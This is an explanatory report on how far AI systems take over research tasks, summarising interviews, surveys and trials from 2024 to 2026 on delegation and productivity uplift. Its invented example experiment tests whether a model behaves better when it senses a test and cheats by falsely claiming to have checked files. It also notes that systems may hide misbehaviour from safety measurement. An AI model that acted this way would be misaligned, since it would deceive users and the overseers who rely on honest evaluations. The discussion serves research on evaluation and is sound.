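# Which research tasks AI handles: researcher reports and field studies, 2024 to 2026

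## What it means to hand a research task to AI, and how it can be measured

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out when they don't. Most of their work is experimental. They test whether a model deceives its users, try training methods that might remove an unwanted behaviour, look inside a model for the cause of something it did, or build monitors that catch bad behaviour in other systems. A smaller part is theoretical, closer to mathematics or philosophy. Since about 2024, researchers in this and related fields have given more and more of their work to AI systems, and several companies and non-profits have tried to measure which parts. Their results are hard to compare, partly because "AI did it" can mean different things.

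An experimental alignment researcher's day looks much like that of anyone else who works on machine learning. She reads papers, chooses a question, writes and debugs code, waits for jobs to finish on a cluster, reads the results, argues about them with colleagues and writes them up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts safety research as part of AI research and development and describes both with the same stages. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which they came up with hypotheses quickly and spent most of their time on implementation.

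### Six phases of research

Economists who study automation usually start from O*NET, an American database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", but the tasks listed there, such as analyzing problems that involve hardware and software, are too broad to be much use. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list for AI research alone, with more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and they split a task wherever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. Epoch AI published it in a newsletter that carries its authors' views rather than the institute's, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)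 uses the six phases to sort the company's own agent use.

An invented experiment shows how the phases fit together. A researcher wants to know whether a model behaves differently when it believes someone is testing it. If it does, companies' pre-release safety tests could make the model look better than it is. She prepares 200 office tasks in which the model could cheat, for example by claiming to have checked a file it never opened. Each task has two versions, one with signs that it is a test and one that looks like an ordinary customer's request. The model does each version five times, producing 2,000 transcripts. A model judge (a language model that grades the work of people or other models) then marks each transcript as honest or not.

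The table gives typical tasks for each phase, taken from Epoch AI's post, OpenAI's descriptions of the phases, and Chan and colleagues' account of the stages. The hours are also invented and are for work she does without AI.

| Phase | Typical tasks | In the invented experiment | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose the next experiment; decide whether to scale up a training recipe | Pick this question over two others | 3 |
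| Design | Develop a research idea; write an engineering specification | Work out the paired versions and what counts as cheating | 7 |
| Build | Write experiment code; make a dataset | Write the 400 prompts, the test program and the judge's instructions | 14 |
| Run | Watch runs and rescue failing ones; keep a cluster healthy | Launch the 2,000 trials and restart those that crash | 4 |
| Analyze | Plot results; look for patterns across runs | Compare the two versions and read transcripts | 6 |
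| Communicate | Write a memo of key takeaways; report status | Write up the result for colleagues | 6 |

Suppose the model cheats in 30 of the 1,000 transcripts with signs of a test and in 90 of the 1,000 without. The signs could explain the gap, but it may have arisen only because the requests without them were also vaguer about what "checking a file" involves. A researcher who notices this while analyzing the results has to go back and fix the design, so the phases of research form a loop.

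Other studies divide the work differently. Chan and colleagues include writing code and collecting data under "designing experiments", while Epoch AI has a separate building phase. So a claim that AI now helps to design experiments may mean only that it writes the code for them.

### Help, supervised delegation and full delegation

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5. At 1 AI is occasionally convenient for looking things up or polishing text. At 2 it speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3 it does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the authors' own judgments, which they call quite subjective.

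Few studies measure this finely, but most of what they report fits three broader degrees: using AI for help, delegation and full delegation. Using AI for help covers ratings 1 and 2. In delegation, a person sets the goal, gives the task to an AI system to carry out, and receives the result. At ratings 3 and 4, the person also supervises along the way, and each time they correct, redirect or take over from the system counts as an intervention. Full delegation, roughly rating 5, is delegation that needs little or no correcting or checking by the person.

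Suppose the researcher reports that AI did 60% of her experiment. She could get that number by counting the hours spent building, running and analyzing, which make up 24 of the 40. She may mean that she kept a chat assistant open during those hours, asked it why a line of code failed, and did the rest herself. She may mean that a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps) wrote the test program, ran the trials and drew the plots, while she read its changes and twice rewrote the judge's instructions. Or she may have given the agent her design on Monday and accepted its result of "3% against 9%" on Wednesday without opening a transcript, in which case she would probably never learn about the vague requests.

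Real figures have the same ambiguity. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, asks separately for the share of work that "currently involves Claude" and the share that staff "could currently fully delegate", without defining either phrase. Anthropic acknowledges that some respondents may have taken full delegation to mean no verification at all, and others to mean light oversight. The delegation question also concerns what staff could hand over, which may be more or less than what they did hand over.

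The percentage also depends on the unit of measurement. An agent that typed nearly every line of the test program would have done almost 100% of the experiment measured by lines of code, but at most 35% measured by hours.

### Well-specified tasks, open-ended tasks and research judgment

A well-specified task has a goal and a test of success that are set before work begins, as in "make the test program run in under an hour and still pass these checks". An open-ended task, such as "find out why the model cheats less when it sees signs of a test", has no clear specification, and the person setting it does not know in advance what the answer looks like. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar range in its employees' careers. A newcomer fixes a broken export button, a more experienced employee investigates why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide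 what the team should build next quarter.

One project can contain both open-ended and well-specified tasks. The invented experiment is open-ended until the researcher has a design, and after that much of the building is well-specified. So when someone reports that an agent "ran an experiment", how much of the research the agent did depends largely on who wrote the design and who chose the measure of success.

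Research judgment, or research taste, means choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Some of it falls outside the deciding phase. The suspicion about vague requests, for example, arises in the middle of the analysis. Epoch AI divided the tasks that call for taste especially finely because people seem to disagree about how soon AI could do them.

People also disagree about how much it matters that humans keep this part. Anthropic says humans have an advantage in research judgment "for now", and considers the objection that choosing the problems matters most. It replies that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI does well. That seems a reasonable description of work with a clear score to improve, but it fits alignment research less well. Chan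 and colleagues point out that safety is harder to measure than capability, since a system that hides its misbehaviour can make it hard to tell whether it has become safer. Deciding which results to trust is a larger part of the job when the score itself is in doubt.

### Speed uplift and value uplift

Uplift is the gain a worker gets from AI compared with working without it. Speed uplift is how many times faster she finishes a given set of tasks. If an agent cut the 24 hours of building, running and analyzing to 2.4, the whole experiment would take 18.4 hours instead of 40, a speed uplift of about 2.2. Even if those phases took no time, the other 16 hours would remain, limiting the speed uplift to 2.5. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports encountering it when AI produced more code and human review became a bottleneck.

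Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI. It can differ from speed uplift because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example. A software engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still divides her day equally between the two, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

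- Her old workload took 8 hours and would now take 6, an uplift of 33%.
- Her new workload takes 8 hours and would once have taken 12, an uplift of 50%.
- The uplift in value lies somewhere between. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

The gap between the three measures grows as AI's help becomes more uneven across tasks. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes one hour, the measures come to 67%, 124% and 200% for the same worker using the same tool.

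METR derives from this that, in general, uplift on old tasks is no greater than uplift in value, which is no greater than uplift on new tasks. The proof assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. The ordering can fail if people overrate their tools or use them mainly to learn how they work.

Task substitution means shifting time towards tasks that AI has made quick to do. Our researcher might ask an agent to build an interactive dashboard for browsing her 2,000 transcripts. The agent takes an hour, while building it by hand would have taken her three days. By that measure, she saved nearly three days, but without AI she would have been content to open fifty transcripts in a text editor. METR calls this a "Cadillac task" when the person does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than the time saved suggests.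 The effect may be common, since the technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 gave higher estimates for AI's effect on their speed than on the value of their work.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Interviews show why people keep one task and give another to AI, but a few dozen conversations cannot establish how common a practice is. Researchers' own accounts of their projects are even more detailed, though they come only from people who chose to write them. Surveys reach many more people at low cost, but respondents have to guess how the work would have gone without AI, and people guess badly. In a study from early 2025, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

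A randomized trial, in which chance decides whether a person may use AI on a task, can show that AI changed how long the task took, but it provides little evidence about people and tasks outside the trial. The bias that arises when these differ from the people and tasks studied, called a selection effect, can grow as AI tools improve. In a February update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) reported more selection in the second trial than in the first. It attributed this mainly to developers expecting more from AI, and partly to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers also said they chose different types of tasks now that they had agents, so even an unbiased measurement of time might not reflect the value of using AI.

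Usage records show what people asked an AI system to do, on a far larger scale than any survey, but seldom what they did with the answer. Analysts can also easily overgeneralize from them. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%, reasoning that people use it for about 11% of work tasks and save 80% of the time on those tasks. METR objects that someone may well translate one paragraph five times faster with Claude without speeding up the rest of their translation as much. If people mostly give Claude the requests it handles best, the records could show a very large speedup even when the gain in value is very small.

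Trials that give an agent a whole project show where the work fails when nobody intervenes, but they cover only a handful of projects, and the organizers choose the question. Counts of finished output, such as merged code or published papers, do not depend on anyone's memory, but they do not separate quantity from value. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) tries to estimate what the figure would imply for research, assuming that new code is as good as old code, line for line, and no more verbose. Under those assumptions, the uplift from coding agents is above 2 but well below 8 in every economic model in the analysis. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

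Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, are the easiest evidence to repeat. Chan and colleagues note that they mainly cover software engineering and leave out much other research work, including coming up with ideas and ranking them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, which also sell the tools in question.

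### From chat assistants to agents

Findings from different years describe different tools. In 2024 most people used chat assistants, asking for a short piece of code and pasting the answer into an editor. Coding agents that edit files and run code themselves spread during 2025, and by 2026 they could work for hours and pass parts of a job to other agents. Using METR's measure, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3, in March 2024, could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes, succeeding half the time. The equivalent task length was an hour and a half for a model of early 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Anthropic also says that users of its agent Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Even the newest models fall short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*, which reports that none of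 the six models it tried on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November 2026 met that standard. The Anthropic staff who said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work were surveyed in August 2025, when the best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

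## Interviews with AI researchers about what can be automated

When chat assistants were still the main tool, almost the only way to find out which parts of AI research a machine might take over was to ask the people doing it. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) draws on hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers, conducted for Epoch AI. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) covers interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, when coding agents were already spreading.

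The researchers' answers about their current work deserve more trust than their predictions. A researcher can report from weekly experience that debugging takes up most of her coding time, but she is guessing when she says that AI won't do her planning before 2029. Most of Owen's participants said they had low confidence in their predictions.

### Why engineering looked easier to automate than ideas

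Four of Owen's participants had worked on large language models, at frontier companies or on leading open-source projects. The other four studied model architectures, ways to improve a model after training, and interpretability (studying how a model works internally). Interpretability is the only one of these fields usually counted as alignment research, so the answers are mostly about making models more capable.

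Owen asked eight AI researchers to describe a typical day and say which of their tasks AI might take over within five years. Implementation took up most of their time, but six of the eight stressed how much depends on planning and choosing hypotheses. One said that if you choose an unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be unimportant too. This researcher needed about five rounds of debugging for a complex method, guessed that debugging took up about 70% of coding time, and found writing the paper the easiest part.

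From these conversations Owen rated how easily AI could take over each task.

| Task | Rating in 2024 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Detailed planning of experiments | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Writing a first version of the code | Easier | Coding assistants would probably keep improving |
| Making code more efficient or scaling it up | Unclear | Mixed opinions about AI's reasoning and reliability |
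| Debugging | Easier | Fixes are easier to verify, and even simple ones save time |
| Organizing large training runs | Unclear | Training data leaves out many of the details |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Often repetitive, though it may need high reliability |
| Analyzing results | Harder | Needs deep reasoning about new situations, and high reliability |

The participants agreed unanimously that automation over the next five years would centre on implementation, rather than on creating hypotheses or analyzing results.

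Reliability explains much of this ranking. Four participants said that if a person has to inspect everything an unreliable AI produces, the inspection can use up the time saved. One imagined asking an agent to try out a method from a paper, only for it to return code that doesn't compile and report failure. The researcher wouldn't know whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. A wrong finding may be harder to notice than a broken program, which is probably why analysis ended up with planning at the hard end of the table, far from debugging.

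Four participants also named open-ended planning as an obstacle. One gave the example of telling an agent to raise a model's score from 75% to 80% by any means it can find. For both reliability and open-ended planning, two of the four expected AI to improve substantially within five years. Three people named reasoning over long contexts, and one of them expected substantial improvement. Two named deep reasoning and two named novelty, but none of them predicted substantial improvement in either. These counts are weak evidence because some obstacles were named by only two people.

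"Novelty" covered brilliant ideas, but also work that could be routine for the person doing it. One participant spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters, which research papers rarely mention. Another had to work out the hidden design of a chip to write faster code for it. An AI system trained on published text would have had few examples of either to learn from.

Two participants raised an objection that would apply even if agents were perfectly reliable. They argued that a researcher who hands over the coding understands the experiment less well, because writing the code herself makes her notice every decision in it. She needs to remember those decisions when a result looks wrong. This is a good argument when the experiment is unfamiliar, but a weak one when she has already run many variations of it.

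### The disagreement over how much an engineering agent would help

Owen's participants differed widely in their forecasts. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. Based on how these two said they spend their time, that could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but few fully automated tasks. Two expected only a modest effect on research, and one of them considered even a 20–50% improvement from AI assistance quite optimistic.

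Owen described two tests then under development and asked participants what would follow if an AI agent could do that kind of work. In one test, the agent has to replace a language model's attention mechanism (the part that relates words in a text to each other) with a version that needs less computation, then retrain the model and measure the result. In the other, it has to fix a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Five participants thought that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would significantly accelerate AI research, and six thought the same of an agent able to debug code.

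Their estimates of the time saved varied widely. One participant, who had spent at least a month trying out variants of attention, said such an agent would automate 60% of their time. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". By Amdahl's law, completely automating 60% of the work makes it at most 2.5 times as fast, while saving three days out of sixty makes it about 1.05 times as fast.

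The two people who were most pessimistic about automation also doubted that agents able to pass these tests would speed up research much. Owen concludes that they may have expected about as much AI progress as the other participants but thought it would be less useful. The participant who spoke of hours or days said that the time-consuming debugging begins when code runs without an error but the results are mathematically wrong. Fixing such a bug is an open-ended task, while the error in Owen's test was explicit and reproducible.

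The five-year forecasts run to 2029, but some have already come true. Agents now write and run experiments from plain-language instructions, as the two most optimistic participants predicted. For example, Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, describes a set-up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly changes some code, trains a model and decides whether to keep the change. This one example doesn't show whether agents have taken over half of anyone's work. The prediction that few tasks would be fully automated also seems to have held for at least a year, since most Anthropic staff said in August 2025 that they could fully delegate only a little of their work. Automation came to engineering first, as all eight participants expected.

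### Bottlenecks other than labour

Forethought asked its five researchers to imagine a company that replaces every employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much cognitive labour. Nobody has worked in such a company, so guesses about its speed are not evidence about how delegating work to AI goes in practice. But the question made the researchers think about what would still slow their work if labour were abundant.

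Most of them named the time experiments take to run. One said researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute (the processing power for training and testing models), so more labour would not help enormously. Three of Owen's eight participants thought companies might prefer to spend scarce compute on experiments rather than agents, and 11 of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 brought up compute as a limit. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster.

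The limit depends on the size of the experiment. Forethought's interviewees said that small experiments mostly have to wait for someone to write the code, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But small experiments can mislead. One researcher pointed out that training a model on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, so someone who tested the idea only on GPT-2 would have dropped it.

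The interviewees also identified work that needs little compute, such as writing better prompts, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrow task) and building the software that lets a model use tools. Much alignment research needs little compute too, including the invented experiment with 2,000 transcripts, which requires no training run. Limited compute therefore probably slows this kind of alignment work less than it slows the development of new models, and easier coding should help it more. None of the five interviewees made that comparison.

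Some of the other bottlenecks would remain even with unlimited compute. One researcher counted it as a "bug" when someone misunderstands a question and realizes it was misguided only after running the experiment. The researcher thought avoiding such mistakes would save a great deal. Another researcher worried that extra workers would create work for each other, such as code review.

The researchers disagreed about how much better anyone could get at choosing experiments. One thought that competent researchers already choose well and that noisy results limit what further thought could add. Another suspected that a few experiments are far more valuable than all the rest, in which case better choices would help enormously. If good choices are common, a person whose only remaining task is choosing experiments contributes little that others couldn't, but if they are rare, she may contribute most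 of the project's value.

### What researchers in 2025 expected to stay human longest

By the time of the 25 interviews, researchers could talk about agents they had used. Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up researchers while people oversee it, then handles parts of a project on its own under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles.

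The early stages are hard to tell apart. Field and colleagues illustrate the speed-up stage with a company researcher's expectation that a coding agent would make them five times faster, and the collaboration stage with the same researcher's expectation that a coding tool would make them three to five times faster. In both remarks, the researcher leaves out who sets the goal and who checks the work.

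Fifteen interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having them to be harder for AI. Some called the missing ability creativity and others called it taste. Two said the problem is validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but someone still has to separate the good ones from the bad. A PhD student said this might be difficult to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ones, and machine learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Field adds in his essay that people can test a program by running it, but have no answer key for which hypotheses will prove promising.

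These researchers expected people to keep something close to research judgment the longest, and some singled out the choosing it involves. A few were less sure that this would remain a separate task. One company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is already almost good enough at machine learning research. The PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with paradigm-shifting ideas, but still expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to train models within a year or two. An idea can be new and useful without changing a field, and it is not obvious how much ordinary research needs ideas that do change one.

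Eight people mentioned coding when asked which milestones would change their minds. A professor wanted to see 10,000 lines of generated code with no errors, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, the software many AI models run on. Five wanted a demonstration, even an unreliable one, such as an AI system training a model with 7 billion parameters with almost no human help. Others proposed a tenfold uplift for AI researchers, or a new training method that an AI system invents and verifies on a model of about 30 billion parameters.

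Field says that AI has passed some of these milestones since the interviews. His examples include Karpathy's set-up, top scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the "AI Scientist" from the company Sakana, which has produced peer-reviewed workshop papers. The Olympiad result is a doubtful example, because one of his interviewees was already citing it during the interviews. The other two are the kind of demonstration interviewees asked for, but Field doesn't say that either meets the more exact thresholds.

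A company researcher guessed that AI was five doublings in task length away from completing tasks that take a person 40 hours, at four months per doubling. That points to the spring or summer of 2027. The twelve hours reported for Claude Opus 4.6 left fewer than two doublings to go. Field warns, though, that the measurement is getting less reliable, because tasks that take people several days are hard to assemble.

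### Why company researchers and academics disagreed

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Of the 21 people who addressed the question clearly, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. The two groups' views overlapped, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

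The interviewees gave several explanations. People who believe in the technology tend to leave universities for companies, where they see sceptical predictions fail repeatedly. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one interviewee said that talk of an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself ever faster) could get a person derided as a crackpot. Companies have investors to impress. These explanations could all be true, and the interviews can't show how much each one contributes.

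How Field and colleagues recruited participants also affects the comparison. They invited 182 people and 25 accepted. They found seven of these by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through recommendations and their own contacts. Even the sceptics in the group were therefore unusually interested in the question. Owen also relied partly on contacts and referrals. Forethought recruited all five of its interviewees that way and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

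The way the answers were sorted may also have affected the split between the groups. Field alone developed the categories, and the researchers used Claude to sort participants' positions on the main questions, including how clear the path looked. The example prompt they published, for a question about releasing models, included the type of organization each person worked for. If the other prompts did too, Claude may have read an ambiguous answer as more confident when it came from a company researcher. The difference between the groups is plausible, and the quotations support it, but its size is uncertain.

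Half of the 20 people with a clear view expected companies to keep their most capable research models to themselves. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 17 of 25, without explaining the difference. If that happens, academics will be judging automation by weaker tools than company researchers use, and the disagreement could grow even if both groups honestly report what they see.

### A poll of four researchers about present speed

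Few of these interviews produced a number for how much AI was already helping. One early estimate came from Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to very rapid AI progress. In a 2025 online discussion, he reported that his team had polled four researchers at frontier AI companies in late 2024, who put the speed-up at about 1.1 to 1.2 times. They were estimating their whole company's progress, rather than their own productivity, compared with having no AI systems from after 2022.

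Lifland later listed five answers, given between November 2024 and March 2025: 1.05–1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. The lowest came from someone who had left frontier research. Without the answer of 2, the average falls from about 1.35 to about 1.18, so one person accounts for nearly half of the apparent gain.

He suspected that the answers were too high anyway. At least two respondents seemed to confuse faster work by researchers with faster progress overall, which also depends on compute and data. In early 2026, METR surveyed a much larger sample of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked them about the value of their own work, which people can observe more easily than a whole company's progress.

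## Surveys of scientists and technical workers

The 38 AI researchers in those interviews can explain why people expect to keep the planning for themselves, but not how common that expectation is or whether scientists in other fields share it. Since 2024, several organizations have surveyed hundreds or thousands of researchers. Most asked scientists which tasks they use AI for. METR asked technical workers a much harder question, how much more valuable AI makes their work.

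### What scientists use AI for

In June 2024, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, two large German research organizations, invited all their employees to take an anonymous survey about AI tools. *Who Uses AI in Research, and for What?* (Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the answers of the 6,215 researchers who completed it. About a quarter of them used AI tools at least once a day, and 22% never used them for work. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2025) lists testing ideas, writing code and drafting papers as the most common uses.

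The German researchers were answering the question "In your research, what do you use AI tools for? Select all that apply". A physicist who once asked a chatbot to find holes in an idea would tick the same box for testing ideas as one who does so every morning, and neither has delegated the choice of what to study. The survey therefore shows that scientists were already using AI for help at every stage of research in 2024, but it provides little evidence about delegation. This is compatible with the views of the AI researchers Owen interviewed that year, who expected AI to have more trouble with hypotheses than with code.

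The researchers used AI more for the tasks that took up most of their time, so what they used it for depended partly on their jobs. In *It's difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision*, an interview in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, the survey's lead author, Marina Chugunova, distinguishes three types of researcher. "Doers", who carry out manual and technical work, were the most sceptical, since a language model has little to offer them. Line managers tended to use AI to polish their texts. Analysts, the third type, do the kind of work closest to experimental alignment research, but Chugunova doesn't say how they used AI.

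Some researchers may also have made little use of AI because they didn't know how to get good answers from it. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition describes a test in which participants saw a picture of a visual phenomenon and had to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify it. A prompt passed if at least one of ten attempts produced the right answer or a suggestion to upload the picture. Only 21% of the researchers wrote a prompt that passed. Describing a picture in words is an unusual task, so the test probably understates how well they could prompt a model about their own field. The result is still a reason not to treat low use of AI for a task in 2024 as evidence that AI couldn't do it.

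In a survey by the publisher Elsevier, 61% of researchers used AI to find recent research and 51% to collect and summarize literature, according to Cursor's *Elsevier reports*. Elsevier's *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* adds that 41% used it to draft grant proposals, 38% to analyze data and 38% to write or draft papers and reports. Respondents preferred to rely on their own expertise to formulate a research question. This fits the German result if scientists like to try out their questions on a chatbot but want to come up with them on their own.

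### Coding agents in the social sciences

The figures above do not separate chat assistants from coding agents. Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). They found that 81% had used generative AI in their research, while only 20% used coding agents.

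These two percentages differ partly because of how the questions were worded. The 81% includes anyone who had used AI for research at least once, while the 20% includes only people who used an agent more than once a week. The second question also covered only command-line tools, so it left out people who used agents through a desktop app. But adoption was still low for a group recruited to a study that offered Claude accounts, since the offer probably attracted people who were curious about AI.

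Respondents mostly used AI for code. Among those who used coding agents, 97% used AI to generate code for analyzing data, as did 77% of the other AI users. Editing prose came next, followed by advice on methods and background on earlier research. Only a third of all AI users had ever used it to draft prose, although drafting was one of the three most common uses in the German survey. Some of this difference may come from the categories, because Anthropic counted editing separately from drafting, and a person who asks a chatbot to rewrite a rough paragraph could call it either.

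Adoption of agents also varied widely between fields. Among economists, 39% used them, as did 25% of political scientists, compared with 6% of researchers in public health and 4% in education. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents weekly, more than twice the share of tenured professors. Anthropic points out that junior researchers are more likely to work directly with code and data. A professor may give an analysis to a doctoral student, who gives it to an agent, and only the student would report using one. Surveys of individuals can therefore miss some of the delegation in a research group, especially if senior people answer for the group.

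People who used agents also reported starting about 10% more empirical projects and posting about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. But there was no evidence that they submitted more papers to journals. Agents may not have been around long enough for the extra projects to reach that stage, or they may help more with getting a project running than with perfecting a paper. Early adopters may also have been more productive already, in which case the agents may not explain the difference in output at all. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it didn't measure quality. Anthropic is running an experiment that gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code.

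Respondents were more confident that AI helps social scientists write more papers than that it improves the social sciences. On a ten-point scale, 88% gave a rating above 5 when asked whether AI makes social scientists more productive at writing publishable papers, but 70% gave a lower rating when asked whether it would make the social sciences better or worse.

### What scientists wanted from AI but did not trust it to do

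*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on interviews of 10 to 15 minutes that Claude conducted with 1,250 people, including 125 scientists. The scientists included physicists, chemists, chemical engineers, data scientists and people from more than 50 other disciplines. The interviews were an attempt to learn why people don't use AI for particular tasks, which a checkbox survey can't show.

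The interviewees mostly used AI to review literature, write and debug code, and write manuscripts. In many cases they didn't think it could yet handle the core of their research, such as generating hypotheses and running experiments. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews, while technical limitations came up in 27%. A mathematician said that checking AI's output took so long that using it saved no time, and an information security researcher made the same complaint about agents. Four of Owen's eight interviewees had made this argument about AI research. A chemical engineer distrusted AI because its answers changed depending on how people phrased the question.

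Yet 91% of the scientists wanted more help from AI. About a third mainly wanted help with writing, but most wanted it throughout their research, including criticism of their experimental designs and help running analyses. Many also hoped for an AI that could come up with new scientific ideas. So these scientists didn't generate hypotheses themselves only because they enjoyed it or thought people should do it. If the main reason is distrust, they will probably delegate more of this work as AI gets more reliable. But a preference for choosing one's own questions, like the one Elsevier found, could persist however much the tools improve.

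Some obstacles would remain even if AI were more reliable. A microbiologist described a bacterial strain that required certain steps when the cells reached particular colours, which people have to see to understand and seldom write down. A mechanical engineer said AI was good at designing experiments, but that the ideal design was often impossible within the available budget, time and number of specimens. The engineer could tell the AI about these limits, but the microbiologist's knowledge is harder to pass on, and much of the work it applies to is done at a laboratory bench. Alignment researchers whose experiments consist of prompts and transcripts have less of this problem, though they too may recognize a suspicious result without being able to say how.

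Anthropic found the participants through crowdwork platforms, so they may be more used to AI than most scientists. They also knew that an AI system was interviewing them. People may also delegate more to AI than they say they do. In the project's general workforce sample, 65% of participants said AI's main role was to work with them, and 35% said it was to do tasks for them. But in Anthropic's usage records, Claude worked with the user on 47% of tasks and performed the task directly on 49%. These were different groups of people, however, and users may have reworked Claude's answers after the conversation ended.

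### How much value technical workers think AI adds

None of these surveys quantifies how much AI helps. METR tried to do so by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included researchers, academics and PhD students, as well as 87 software engineers and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through GitHub, academic directories, X, and its own staff and their professional networks, and paid about 70% of them an average of $200. On average, they had 12 years of programming experience and had used AI for programming for 19 months and coding agents for 7 months.

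Most earlier surveys of this kind asked how much faster AI made people. METR included a question about speed but also asked about value in three ways, telling respondents to count what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

- How many months would it have taken to deliver work as valuable as last month's without AI?
- How many copies of the respondent, with the same skills and knowledge but without AI, would the team need to hire as a replacement?
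- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI?

The median answers for value uplift ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, while the median speed uplift was 3. METR intended the first and last questions to be inverses, so someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value without it. But answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR had also expected higher numbers for the copies question, because work is hard to split between several people, but did not clearly find them. Answers to the three versions were at least moderately correlated, so respondents weren't answering at random, but the range of 1.4 to 2 partly reflects differences in wording.

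METR also asked one of these questions about other years. The median respondent put the value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speed uplift of about 1.32 that software developers in a METR trial around that time thought they were getting. This suggests that people remembered their impressions fairly well, but those impressions may have been wrong, since the developers in the trial actually worked more slowly with AI.

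The survey could have helped show which research tasks account for the gain. METR asked respondents how they divided their working time between activities and how heavily they used AI for each, but says it did not have the capacity to analyze everything it collected. No later analysis of the survey appears in METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research notes, which runs to 30 November 2026. The answers about time may also be hard to use, because when METR flagged suspicious answers, by far the most common problem was a logically impossible division of working time. METR removed ten people who had too many flags.

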